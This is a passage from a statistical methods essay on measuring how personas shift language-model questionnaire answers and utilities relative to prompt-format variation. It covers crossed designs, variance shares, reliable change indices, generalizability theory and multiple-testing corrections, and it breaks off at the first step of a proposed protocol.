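A researcher who used only instruction 1 would report a persona effect of two steps, and one who used only instruction 2 would report none. A researcher who used a crossed design would test all four cells and find that the personas differ by one step on average, that the instructions do not differ on average, and that the persona effect depends on the instruction, which statisticians call an interaction. The crossed design also lets the researcher divide up the total variation among the four cells. Here the persona accounts for half of it, the interaction for the other half, and the instruction for none.

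### A design with five components

Schwager and colleagues crossed personas with four kinds of format change. They took five personas from Nemotron, a collection of synthetic descriptions of people, and worded each one in five ways. They combined these with five task instructions, five wordings of each questionnaire item and five sets of option symbols, which gave 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts per item. The items came from the Big Five Inventory, which measures the five main personality traits, and the Short Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. They tested thirteen open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

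The variants resemble choices that researchers make. The item "Is talkative" also appears as "Has a lot to say" and "Is often chatting". Schwager and colleagues adapted the instructions from published studies. One instruction presents the task as a psychological evaluation and advises the model not to overthink, while another asks it to match its answers to its description.

For each prompt, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the five answers. To compare two such distributions, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps it has to move, that turns one distribution into the other. On a five-point scale it equals

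W = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + |F(3) − G(3)| + |F(4) − G(4)|

where F(k) and G(k) are the probabilities that the two distributions give to answer k or any lower answer.

Suppose a model puts all its probability on "agree" under one prompt and splits it evenly between "agree" and "neutral" under another. Half of the probability has to move one step, so the distance is 0.5. If the second split had been between "agree" and "strongly disagree", half would have to move three steps, and the distance would be 1.5. The measure also reflects changes in spread. A model that always answers "neutral" and one that splits evenly between the two extremes have the same average, but the distance between them is 2.

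To divide the variation among the components, Schwager and colleagues calculated the distance d between every pair of the N = 3,125 prompts for an item:

total variation = (1/N) Σ d²

They then repeated the sum using only pairs that share, for example, the same instruction, dividing by 625, the number of prompts with each instruction, and adding up the five results. If the instruction matters a lot, prompts that share one give similar answers, and this within-instruction variation is small. The share that a component explains is

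R² = (total variation − variation within its levels) / total variation

With ordinary numbers in place of distributions, this is the standard analysis of variance. The artefact share compares the four format components with the persona:

artefact share = (sum of R² for the four format components) / (the same sum + R² for the persona)

Suppose the persona explains 30% of the variation, the instruction 15%, the symbols 15%, the item wording 4% and the persona wording 2%. The artefact share is 36/66, or 55%, even though the persona explains twice as much as any other component. If all five explained the same amount, the share would be 80%. A share below 50% is a demanding standard because the persona must explain more variation than the four format components combined.

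### Results for 13 small models

Changing the prompt format alone shifted the answers considerably. For a fixed persona and item, answers to two equivalent prompts differed on average by 0.50 to 1.05 steps on the Big Five Inventory, depending on the model. Larger models were not always more consistent.

| Family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.82 (1 billion parameters) | 0.58 (8 billion) |
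| Qwen3 | 1.05 (0.6 billion) | 0.58 (14 billion) |
| Ministral 3 | 0.50 (3 billion) | 0.59 (14 billion) |
| Gemma 4 | 0.54 (E2B) | 0.64 (E4B) |

In most models, changing the instructions or option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the item or the persona did. The Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions and the Llama models to symbols. Exceptions included the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, which reacted unusually strongly to the wording of the items. Llama 3.2 1B barely responded to some components, apparently because it failed to process them, so a weak reaction is not always a good sign.

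In the smallest models, the persona explained almost none of the variation. Its share grew with model size, but some items on the Big Five Inventory still had an artefact share above 50% in the 14-billion-parameter models. Results were worse on the Short Dark Triad, where the median artefact share was between 80% and 100% in most models. This means that on a typical item, the persona explained no more than the average format component did.

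### What the artefact share leaves out

Much of the variation does not appear in the artefact share. Schwager and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so there was no sampling noise, and any variation the five components do not explain individually must come from interactions between them. In the invented example at the start of this section, the artefact share is 0%, although the persona effect vanishes under one of the instructions. Such interactions are likely, because an instruction to match the description points the model back to its persona and most of the other instructions do not. The analysis does not separate interactions between persona and instruction, which make a persona effect less reliable, from those between instruction and symbols, which concern only the format.

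The personas were also poorly suited to the questions. Antonia Crockett's description mentions street photography, yoga, mentoring and late-night coding, which gives a model little basis for rating how talkative or narcissistic she is. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, used much more direct personas. Their description of low conscientiousness includes "extremely messy", "extremely lazy" and "extremely disorganized", and the model then rates statements such as "I get chores done right away". Across models that included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, personas set to low, medium and high levels of a trait shifted the personality scores predictably. Personas like these would probably lower the artefact share in the crossed design without making any model less sensitive to format. The artefact share therefore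 depends on the particular combination of model, personas, questions and format variants.

Long descriptions may also dilute the details that matter. When Zhou and colleagues placed a single trait inside a full personal profile, it kept only 2–10% of the effect it had on its own. The models they tested had no instruction tuning. The length of the prompt or the position of the trait could also have caused the drop, rather than the other details in the profile.

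Two other choices by Schwager and colleagues probably affect the result in opposite directions. They did not reverse the order of the options, a format change that often has large effects. They also relied on answer probabilities, which can exaggerate differences between formats compared with written answers. Most of the models put 10–15% of their probability on text other than the five options, and the two larger Ministral models put over 30% there. This cannot fully explain the differences between formats, because the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models put less than 3% outside the options and still moved by about 0.6 steps. But their written answers might have been steadier.

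The 13 models are also far weaker than current frontier models, and the questions measure personality rather than values. It is much easier to predict a Marxist persona's answer to a question on taxation than to predict Antonia Crockett's talkativeness from her hobbies. The method can be used with political questionnaires, but the figures should not be assumed to hold for them.

### Rewording the persona

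In *Stable Personas*, by contrast, the persona explained over 92% of the variance in self-reports. The study crossed personas with three wordings in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The personas had low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and the questionnaire measured those same symptoms on a scale from 0 to 36. Average scores ran from 1.2 for the low persona to 29.0 for the high one, so the personas were bound to account for most of the variance. The study also kept the questionnaire's instructions and option symbols fixed, which were the components that mattered most in the smaller models.

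Even so, the wording had a large effect on one persona. The table shows the average self-reported scores.

| Persona | Described with words such as "often" | Described with numerical ratings | Paraphrased and reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate symptoms | 21.1 | 15.1 | 19.3 |
| High symptoms | 28.2 | 30.1 | 28.6 |

The models averaged 14.7 without a persona, so the moderate persona raised the score by 6.4 points in one wording and by 0.4 in another. The variance analysis attributes only 0.5% of the variance to wording, partly because it assumes each wording shifts every persona's score by the same amount. Numerical ratings lowered the moderate persona's score and raised the high persona's, so the two shifts partly cancel and the analysis counts the rest as unexplained variation.

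The size of the effect also depended on the measure. It was large in all three wordings of the persona when other language models rated short stories that the tested models had written about their working day. The default condition scored 2.2, and the moderate persona scored between 13.4 and 17.6.

Other studies have also found that a persona effect keeps its direction when the prompt changes. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) measured the pleasantness of the emotions that simulated people reported in four situations. A neurotic personality lowered the score by 0.20 to 0.40 compared with a stable one, while two paraphrases of the prompt moved scores by at most 0.06. Even if a paraphrase had raised the neurotic score by 0.06 and lowered the stable score by 0.06, the neurotic score would still have been at least 0.08 lower. Removing the personality text reduced every gap to less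 than 0.01.

The effects of native-speaker personas were less consistent across wordings. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, answers under all three persona wordings gave less practical guidance than answers written in the language on all eight measures, and the difference was significant under every wording on six of them. But the reductions in emotional expressiveness and attention to the other person's feelings were weaker when the persona was described as someone who "currently uses" the language rather than as a native speaker.

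*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared three wordings of a demographic persona with four designs for the simulated participant. In all four combinations of model and study, scores varied less across the wordings than across the designs, although wording still moved them by up to 13.3 percentage points. Comparing four designs with only three wordings slightly favours this result, because the range of four scores tends to be larger than the range of three, by about 20% for random draws from a normal distribution.

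The personas with the strongest effects can also change between prompt wordings even when the direction of the effects stays the same. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much training amplified the effect of each personal attribute, and compared the estimates under different wordings. The estimates looked almost identical, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but these were calculated without subtracting the average. When Zhou and colleagues subtracted it, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. If three attributes have values of 10, 11 and 12 under one wording and 12, 11 and 10 under another, the correlation without subtracting the average is 0.99, even though the order has reversed.

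### Low variation and persona accuracy

A model whose answers vary less across formats does not necessarily follow a persona better. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) told small or older models to answer as people with each of the 32 combinations of high and low scores on five traits. The models answered in three formats, based on numbers, phrases and letters. Fine-tuning the models on essays by real people reduced the spread of the answers by about 15–33%, which Rajput and colleagues interpret as greater reliability.

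However, Rajput and colleagues calculated the spread over the 32 profiles, which should differ in their answers. If the calculation pools the profiles, part of the reduction could come from the fine-tuned models distinguishing less between them. The accuracy results fit this concern. The best model reproduced only three of the 32 full profiles, and it was not one of the fine-tuned models.

Some personas are also more consistent across tasks than others. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open-weight models the same personas in surveys, essays, social media posts and chats. They measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 when every response shows the same trait and 1 when responses are evenly divided. For Llama 3.3 70B, average entropy was 0.07 for happy and sad personas, 0.23 for occupations, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for political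 views. Much of the political inconsistency came from tasks that gave little opportunity to express political views, such as a question about the persona's taste in music. Reusens and colleagues counted neutral responses as inconsistent, so the higher figure does not mean that the models often switched political sides.

### Roles, rating scales and reasons in a hiring task

The table gives more detailed results from the cover-letter experiment by Khan and colleagues. For each of six cultural dimensions, GPT-4o rewrote 100 letters to express opposed values. The columns show the effect sizes for changing the model's role, changing the number of points on the rating scale and asking for reasons. Effects marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

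| Cultural dimension | Role | Number of scale points | Giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.293 | 0.069 | 0.178 (n.s.) |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.064 (n.s.) | 0.088 | 0.487 |
| Long- or short-term outlook | 0.367 | 0.067 | 0.770 |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.088 (n.s.) | 0.031 (n.s.) | 0.283 |
| Acceptance of hierarchy | 0.106 (n.s.) | 0.046 | 0.015 (n.s.) |
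| Avoidance of uncertainty | 0.338 | 0.043 | 0.298 (n.s.) |

The role had a larger effect than the number of scale points on five of the six dimensions, though only three of those role effects were significant. Giving reasons had a larger effect than the role on three dimensions.

The role and scale-point columns each give the standard deviation of three average ratings. If the two groups are equal in size, the column for reasons gives half the gap between their average ratings, which is the standard deviation of those two averages. The formulas are therefore closely related, but for the same gap between the highest and lowest average, three conditions give a figure 6–18% smaller than two.

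The units are a bigger problem. Khan and colleagues describe rescaling ratings to run from 0 to 1, except when they compared joint and separate ratings of the letters. On that scale, half the gap between two averages cannot exceed 0.5, yet the effect of reasons on long-term outlook is 0.770. Unless the groups were very unequal, the reasons column must use a wider scale, and the role column may too. If the role effects are in raw points on a five-point scale, dividing them by four to convert them would make the role's effect larger than that of the number of scale points on three dimensions instead of five. If the ratings run from −1 to 1, the role effects would be halved, and the role's effect would still be larger on five.

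The effect of giving reasons is also hard to interpret, because the prompt told the models to explain their rating before giving it, but its template placed the rating first. A model that followed the template would have written its reasons too late to affect the rating. In that case, the difference came from being asked to explain, or simply from the longer prompt.

### Question order, reasoning and model size

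*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) tested models ranging from one billion to several hundred billion parameters on two personality questionnaires. For each of 250 random question orders, a model answered the questions one at a time in a single conversation. The answer options stayed in the same order, so any change in an answer came from the questions and answers before it. The temperature was 0 in the main experiments. Schwager and colleagues later used the same questionnaires and took their rewordings of the items from this study.

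The experiment included a default assistant, a teacher, a Buddhist monk and two personas based on clinical diagnoses, antisocial personality disorder and schizophrenia. As expected, the clinical personas scored lower than the assistant on positive traits and higher on negative ones, while the teacher did the reverse. The personas also affected how much answers varied across question orders, with less variation for the monk and more for the persona with schizophrenia.

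The limits of the scale may partly explain this. An answer already at 1 or 5 can move in only one direction, so a persona with extreme views leaves less room for format effects. Tosato and colleagues raise this possibility for larger models, whose scores were more extreme and more stable. The ADHD personas show a similar pattern, with standard deviations of 1.5 points for low symptoms, 2.6 for high symptoms and 4.0 for moderate ones.

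Larger models were more consistent, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on single questions. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. But a standard deviation of 0.3 can come from small changes, such as a model answering 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth. Averaging nine such questions would reduce it to 0.1 if the answers changed independently, though answers in the same conversation may well change together.

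Reasoning made the answers less consistent. Variation increased with reasoning effort in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, and the reasoning versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude varied more than the non-reasoning versions. Yet with reasoning, the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models generally assigned a higher probability to each final answer. A likely explanation is that different runs produce different arguments, and each argument makes one answer much more probable. If so, the probability of the final answer understates how much a reasoning model's answers vary. Tosato and colleagues ran this experiment at a temperature of 0.6, so the variation reflects both question order and random sampling.

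They also tested 100 paraphrases of each question. Paraphrasing added to the variation from question order in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not significantly in the 19 smaller ones. This test and the one on reasoning used only the assistant persona, so they do not show whether the effects of the other personas would persist with paraphrased questions or reasoning.

### Small persona shares and large shifts in utilities

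A persona can explain little of the variation on a questionnaire and still reorder a model's utilities, as the evil persona did in Gemma 3 27B. One reason is that questionnaire studies and utility studies measure different things. If a new instruction raises the answer to every item by half a step, the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 on every item, about as large as the typical format effect in Schwager and colleagues' experiment. But the correlation between the two sets of answers is 1, because their order has not changed. Utility studies compare personas by correlation, so shifts of this kind don't affect their results. A general tendency to agree also can't affect pairwise choices.

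The personas also differed. Gilg and colleagues chose theirs to be far apart, and several of the prompts state which tasks the character likes or hates. In Schwager and colleagues' experiment, the persona's share of the variation also grew with model size, and Gemma 3 27B is larger than any model they tested.

Converting correlations to distances gives a rough comparison. If two sets of utilities have the same mean and a variance of 1, the average squared difference between them is 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. For the default assistant and the "helpful assistant" control persona, r was 0.975, so the average squared difference is 0.05. For the default and the evil persona, r was −0.146, so it is 2.29, about 46 times as large. To have as large an effect as the evil persona, a change of format would have to leave the utilities almost uncorrelated with the originals.

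The margin is much smaller for milder personas. A persona whose utilities correlated with the default at 0.9 would be at a squared distance of 0.2, and a format change that lowered the correlation to 0.9 would move the utilities just as far. The control persona does not show how likely such a format effect is, because Gilg and colleagues did not vary the question wording or the labels. A crossed experiment on utilities would have to run each persona under several question wordings and several sets of labels.

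## How large a persona effect must be to count

A crossed design gives one persona effect for each format, and these effects usually differ. Someone who calls the overall result "real" may be making any of four claims:

- The average effect differs from zero.
- The effect is large compared with the variation that formats typically cause.
- The effect has the same direction under nearly every format.
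- The effect is large enough to matter for some purpose.

With enough formats, even an average shift of a tenth of a point will be statistically distinguishable from zero, although a single rewording of the prompt moves the score much more. The average shift can also be large even when the persona has the opposite effect in some formats. A shift can be large and consistent across formats without changing anything that users or researchers care about.

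### One prompt or ten

Suppose a model's score on some scale has a standard deviation of 0.6 across prompt formats, both with and without a persona, and the persona raises the average score by 1.5. The researcher repeats each prompt often enough to make sampling noise negligible.

If the researcher uses one prompt with the persona and a differently formatted one without it, each score contains its own format error. The variances of the two errors add, so the difference has a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85. A persona with no effect would produce a difference within 1.96 standard deviations of zero 95% of the time, which gives a threshold of

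1.96 × √2 × 0.6 ≈ 1.66

The shift of 1.5 is too small to count. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses the same formula to find the smallest difference a benchmark can detect between two AI systems when a language model grades their answers.

A result that falls short of the threshold does not show that the persona has no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 3.16, so the true effect could be zero or twice the observed one. The researcher also needs to get the 0.6 figure from elsewhere, because they cannot tell from two prompts how much format matters.

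Now suppose the researcher writes ten formats and runs each one with and without the persona. This gives ten matched differences, with an average of 1.5. Assume for now that the format effects in the two conditions are independent, so that a wording that raises the score without the persona is no more likely to raise it with the persona. Each difference still has a standard deviation of 0.85, but their average has a standard error of only 0.85/√10, or 0.27. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.26, because the researcher must estimate the standard deviation from ten differences. The threshold becomes

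2.26 × 0.85 / √10 ≈ 0.61

The shift now passes easily, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 2.11.

The ratio of the shift to the format variation is 1.5/0.6, or 2.5, in both designs. Averaging over more formats improves the estimate of the persona's average effect, but it does not make the model less sensitive to format. A score from a single format will still have a format error of about 0.6. If the errors are normal, a random prompt with the persona will score higher than a random prompt without it 96% of the time, whether the researcher tested ten formats or a thousand.

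With 100 matched formats, the threshold falls to about 0.17, so a weaker persona that shifts the score by 0.3 passes. But a random prompt with that persona would score higher than a random prompt without it only 64% of the time.

In the original example, the persona effect is positive under about 96% of formats, so a test of ten formats would find a positive effect in all ten about two times in three. A researcher who wants to claim a consistent direction should decide in advance how many exceptions to allow. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) set such a rule before testing two new phrasings of a formal survey-style prompt. Two measures of accuracy had to change in the same direction as they had with the original formal prompt in at least four of six combinations of model and question. This standard is lenient for a single measure,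 since random changes would meet it 34% of the time but would match in all six combinations only 1.6% of the time.

### Format effects that cancel out

Format effects are rarely fully independent between the persona and no-persona conditions. If an instruction raises the score by the same amount in both, its effect cancels out of a matched difference. The table shows how the thresholds change when the two conditions share part of the format variance, with the total format standard deviation held at 0.6.

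| Share of format variance common to both conditions | Standard deviation of the persona effect across formats | Threshold with one matched format | Threshold with ten matched formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 1.66 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.18 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, provide some evidence about this share. They had ten Mistral and Qwen models play 100 shoppers and say whether they would buy sneakers or boots, using many paraphrases of each request. In the nine models whose answers varied, between 9% and 48% of the variance from paraphrasing was shared across personas. Matching would therefore remove some of the format error but leave more than half. These estimates come from one simple task, and other kinds of format change may behave differently.

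Format effects that personas share cause a different problem when researchers treat personas as independent observations. Helm and Priebe split the paraphrases about sneakers into two groups and tested whether 50 personas preferred one group to the other. Both groups described the same product, so any difference the test found was a false positive. A standard sign test, which counts how many personas lean each way, should produce a false positive 5% of the time. In the nine models, it produced one 31% to 72% of the time, because one paraphrase can push many personas in the same direction.

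Treating a questionnaire's 62 answers as independent evidence for a persona effect causes the same problem.

Helm and Priebe's solution is to make the paraphrase the unit of analysis. Applied to a persona effect, the test has three steps:

1. For each format, average the difference between the scores with and without the persona over all items and repeats.
2. Average these differences over the formats.
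3. Randomly reverse the signs of the per-format differences many times, and count how often the new average is at least as far from zero as the original.

That proportion is the p-value. The method works because, if the persona had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. In the sneaker test, the method produced false positives between 2% and 8% of the time. With five formats, the signs can form only 32 patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Ten formats allow a p-value as low as 0.002.

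Adding paraphrases also helped more than adding repeats. With 50 personas and 100 answers per persona for each product, the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model showed a significant preference in 49% of tests when the answers came from five paraphrases repeated 20 times each, and in 100% when they came from 20 paraphrases repeated five times each.

### Reliable change in psychology

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when they judge whether a patient has changed after therapy, because the patient's test score would vary somewhat even if the patient had stayed the same. *Clinical Significance* (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) describes a reliable change index that compares the change in score with the test's measurement error.

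Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, explains the calculation. Each observed score is a true score plus an error. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of those errors, and researchers estimate it from the spread of scores in a group, s, and the test's reliability, r:

SEM = s √(1 − r)

A change involves two scores and therefore two errors, so its standard error is √2 × SEM. The index divides the observed change by that figure:

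RC = (x₂ − x₁) / (√2 × SEM)

A reliable change index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable change. Jacobson and Truax give the example of a patient whose score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a test with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. The standard error of measurement is 3.35, the standard error of the change is 4.74, and the index is 3.16, so the change is reliable.

For language models, the threshold depends heavily on how researchers measure reliability. Suppose that scores vary across personas with a standard deviation of 2. If repeating identical prompts gives a reliability of 0.99, the SEM is 0.2 and a shift of 0.55 looks reliable. If changing the format gives a reliability of 0.91, the SEM is 0.6 and the same rule gives the single-prompt threshold of 1.66.

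Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) make the narrower comparison in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*. They prefixed requests for product recommendations with descriptions such as "I'm a [type of buyer]". Changing the description changed the recommended brands more than repeating the same prompt did, so the effect was larger than sampling noise. The template stayed fixed, so the result doesn't show whether the effect was also larger than format variation.

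The index also needs an error estimate that fits each score. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) used the index to find exam questions on which a new model version had become more or less accurate, using ten samples per question. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a change in accuracy of 0.167 counted as reliable. By that standard, a single deterministic run missed 179 of 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes it showed were unreliable.

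Those counts rely on one SEM for all 2,000 questions, more than half of which both versions always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. Such questions show no sampling noise, so they lower the SEM. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, chance alone produces a difference of at least 0.2 in about half of all comparisons. The single SEM appears far too small for questions of this kind, although Cacioli suggests it is conservative. A persona with moderate views may also need a higher threshold than one whose answers are at the ends of the scale.

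### Reliable change and meaningful change

Jacobson and Truax separate reliable change from change that matters to the patient. If people on a diet lose two pounds on average and their results barely vary, the effect size can be very large even though the weight loss is trivial. Jacobson and Truax therefore also ask whether the patient has moved into the range of a healthy population.

In their example, the average score is 40 among people with the disorder and 60 among people without it. The patient who reached 47.5 had changed reliably but was still below the midpoint of 50. The patient would pass a looser cutoff of 45, which is two standard deviations below the healthy average. The data do not determine which of these cutoffs is right.

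A study of political personas could set a similar standard with human answers to the same questionnaire. If left-wing voters average −4 and right-wing voters +4, a persona that moves a model from −3 to −0.5 may have a reliable effect, but the model still scores closer to the left-wing voters. For a model that makes decisions, the standard might instead be the share of decisions that the persona changes.

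Researchers should compare the confidence interval with whichever standard they choose. In the worked example with ten formats, the interval ran from 0.89 to 2.11. If a shift must be at least 1.0 to matter, the study has shown that the persona has an effect, but not quite that the effect is large enough.

### Splitting the variance into its sources

The reliable change index combines all errors into one figure. Generalizability theory, which researchers in educational testing developed, estimates the sources of error separately. It can then predict how much an average would improve with more formats, items or repeats. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to apply it when language models grade students' writing. In a persona study, the object of measurement is the persona, and each score is the sum of several parts:

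score = overall mean + persona + format + item + persona × format + persona × item + format × item + persona × format × item + sampling

The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. A study needs repeated samples of each prompt to separate the three-way interaction from sampling noise.

Suppose that a study compares two personas using the same n_f formats, n_i items and n_r repeats. The variance of the error in the difference between their average scores is

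2 × [ σ²_pf / n_f + σ²_pi / n_i + σ²_pfi / (n_f n_i) + σ²_e / (n_f n_i n_r) ]

where the subscripts p, f and i stand for persona, format and item, and σ²_e is the sampling variance. The main effects of format and item do not appear, because both personas face the same formats and items. The persona × item term matters only for claims that go beyond the questionnaire. If the claim concerns the Political Compass Test itself, its items are fixed and the term drops out.

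Only using more formats reduces the persona × format term. If σ²_pf is 0.36, a study with one format has an error of at least 0.85 in the difference, however many questions it includes. Anand found an equivalent limit in benchmarks that use one language model as a judge. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, reliability with a single judge could not exceed 0.60, however many tasks were used. The limit was 0.80 when Anand excluded three judges, one of them deliberately weak, leaving six current ones.

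Kishore uses simulated data to show that repeating a prompt can make scores look more reliable than they are. Five repeats of the same prompt on the same model agreed closely, with a median of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But the generalizability coefficient, which estimates how well the scores would hold up under other prompts and models, was 0.74 for one rating and 0.78 for five repeats. It rose to 0.88 for four ratings spread over two prompts and two models. These numbers illustrate the method and are not estimates for real models.

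*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* also argues that one sample per prompt cannot separate prompt effects from sampling noise. In that study, differences between repeated runs of the same prompt accounted for 10.6% of the variance in originality and 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas. The paper relates this problem to the fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers treat a few sampled stimuli as if they were the whole population. A persona study would commit this fallacy if it tested three wordings and drew conclusions about wording in general.

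A large persona × format interaction limits what a study can claim, even when the average effect is clearly above zero. Suppose a persona raises the score by 1.5 on average, but its effect has a standard deviation of 2 across formats. With ten formats the threshold is 1.43, so the average passes. Yet the persona would lower the score under about 23% of formats. Adding formats would make the average more precise but would not reduce that percentage. The researcher can say that the persona raises the average score over these formats, but not that it raises the score in general. Checking which formats reverse the effect may support a narrower claim, such as one about prompts that tell the model to stay in character.

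Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, offer a simple summary for comparing a shift with format variation. They divide the variance in a model's answers into parts due to what a user wants, how the user phrases it, and the model's remaining uncertainty. Their ratio, with persona in place of purpose, is

meaningful share = persona variance / (persona variance + phrasing variance)

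In the worked example, the two average scores each lie 0.75 from their midpoint, so the persona variance is 0.75², or 0.56. The phrasing variance is 0.36, so the meaningful share is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.36), or 61%. More formats would make this estimate more precise but would not systematically raise it. Unlike the artefact share, the meaningful share counts persona × format interactions as noise, because phrasing variance is measured separately within each persona.

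An error that every format shares would not show up in any of these figures. In Kishore's simulation, the graders gave longer answers higher scores under all the prompts, which increased the apparent reliability. Similarly, if a persona makes a model agree with every statement, that agreement could look like a stable change in values.

### Correcting correlations between utilities

Studies compare fitted utilities by correlation, so a threshold in points does not apply to them. Measurement error pulls correlations towards zero. A correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904 estimates the correlation without that error:

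corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of utilities. The table shows the result for an observed correlation of 0.5.

| Reliability of both sets | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.975 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 |

Noise explains most of the difference between the two sets at the lower reliability and almost none of it at the higher one, which equals the correlation Gilg and colleagues found between the default assistant and their control persona.

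Suppose one persona's utilities correlate at 0.9 across formats, another's correlate at 0.8, and the two personas' utilities correlate with each other at 0.84. Dividing 0.84 by √(0.9 × 0.8) gives 0.99, so there is no sign of a difference beyond measurement error, although 0.84 alone could look like a modest shift in values.

In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker notes that the correction does not improve the measurements, that its results are not comparable with uncorrected correlations, and that it is unsuitable for hypothesis tests. The correction also magnifies uncertainty. With 50 outcomes, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.68. If both measures have a reliability of 0.6, the corrected interval runs from 0.43 to 1.14, although no correlation can exceed 1.

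The formula assumes that the errors in the two sets of utilities are independent. If a wording favours the same outcomes under both personas, the observed correlation will be too high. Comparing one persona's utilities under one wording with the other persona's utilities under a different wording avoids this. Each persona also needs its own reliability estimate.

### Choosing a yardstick and a set of formats

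Requiring a persona effect to exceed the gap between the highest and lowest scores across formats penalizes studies that test more formats, because the expected gap grows with the number of formats. An industrial quality-control table in Oregon State University's *Publications and Resources on Statistical Process Control (SPC)* gives the expected range of normal values as 1.13 standard deviations for two observations, 2.33 for five and 3.08 for ten. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the expected range is about 1.85 for ten formats and 1.40 for five. The persona effect of 1.5 would therefore fail this test in a study with ten formats but pass it in a less thorough study with five.

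The range across ten wordings is the largest of 45 pairwise differences, whereas a persona effect is a single difference that the researcher planned in advance to measure. The range can still give a rough idea of the standard deviation. For example, Röttger and colleagues found a three-point range on the Political Compass Test across ten wordings, which suggests a standard deviation of about one point.

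The noise floor also depends on which formats the researcher includes. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, asked models about 20 brands in eight languages and scored how positive the answers were. Language accounted for 26.5% of the variance and brand for 1.5%. Without English, the figures were 5.1% and 2.2%. The automated scorer labelled 591 of 1,620 English answers negative, compared with 77 of 11,313 answers in the other seven languages. Żatuchin warns that the scorer may have treated English differently. A single unusual variant can therefore account for most of the noise floor, and the cause may be the scoring rather than the model's answers.

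According to Kishore, a paraphrase that adds a new criterion measures something else and inflates the error, while near-identical paraphrases hide error that other reasonable prompts would reveal. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts check that they are equivalent before data collection. Schwager and colleagues add that perfect equivalence would defeat the purpose, because a model would give identical answers to variants it could not distinguish. In their experiment, rewordings of items and personas usually had the smallest effects, and these were also the variants whose equivalence was easiest to dispute.

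### Testing many personas

A 5% significance threshold sets the false-positive rate for a single comparison. A study that tests 20 personas with no effect has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant shift, if the tests are independent. Testing those personas on each of 62 propositions would produce about 62 false positives.

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. With 20 personas, each p-value must be below 0.0025. In the sign-reversal test with ten formats, a persona's p-value can be that low only if its effect has the same direction in all ten. Studies with many comparisons can instead control the expected share of false positives among their significant results, which is less strict.

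Choosing the most striking questions after seeing the results creates the same problem but is harder to notice. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found that demographic personas barely changed most answers to the World Values Survey but shifted a smaller set more strongly. An average over the whole survey could miss such shifts. But the largest of many differences will be partly due to chance, so a researcher who picks out a few questions should retest them with new prompt formats.

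### Why no single multiple works

A rule such as "the persona effect must be twice the format standard deviation" would be easy to apply. If format effects are normal and independent, a persona effect of one format standard deviation means that a single random prompt with the persona scores higher than a single random prompt without it 76% of the time. At two standard deviations the figure is 92%, and at three it is 98%.

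However, the ratio alone does not show whether the average effect differs from zero. A shift of half a standard deviation can be statistically significant with 100 formats, while a shift of 2.5 standard deviations may not be with one prompt per condition. The required ratio depends on the purpose. A 76% chance may be enough for a study of average tendencies, but not for a company that will deploy one fixed prompt and needs the persona to work.

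The ratio is also uncertain. With ten formats, an estimated standard deviation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 1.10. Even if the shift of 1.5 were exact, the ratio could be from 1.4 to 3.6.

### A minimal protocol

The following steps cover the four claims with a moderate number of answers. Asking 62 items in ten formats, five times each, under a default condition, a control persona and one test persona requires 9,300 answers.

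1. Before collecting data, state which score the persona should change, in which direction, and how large a shift would matter. Base that size on an outside standard, such as a gap between groups of people.
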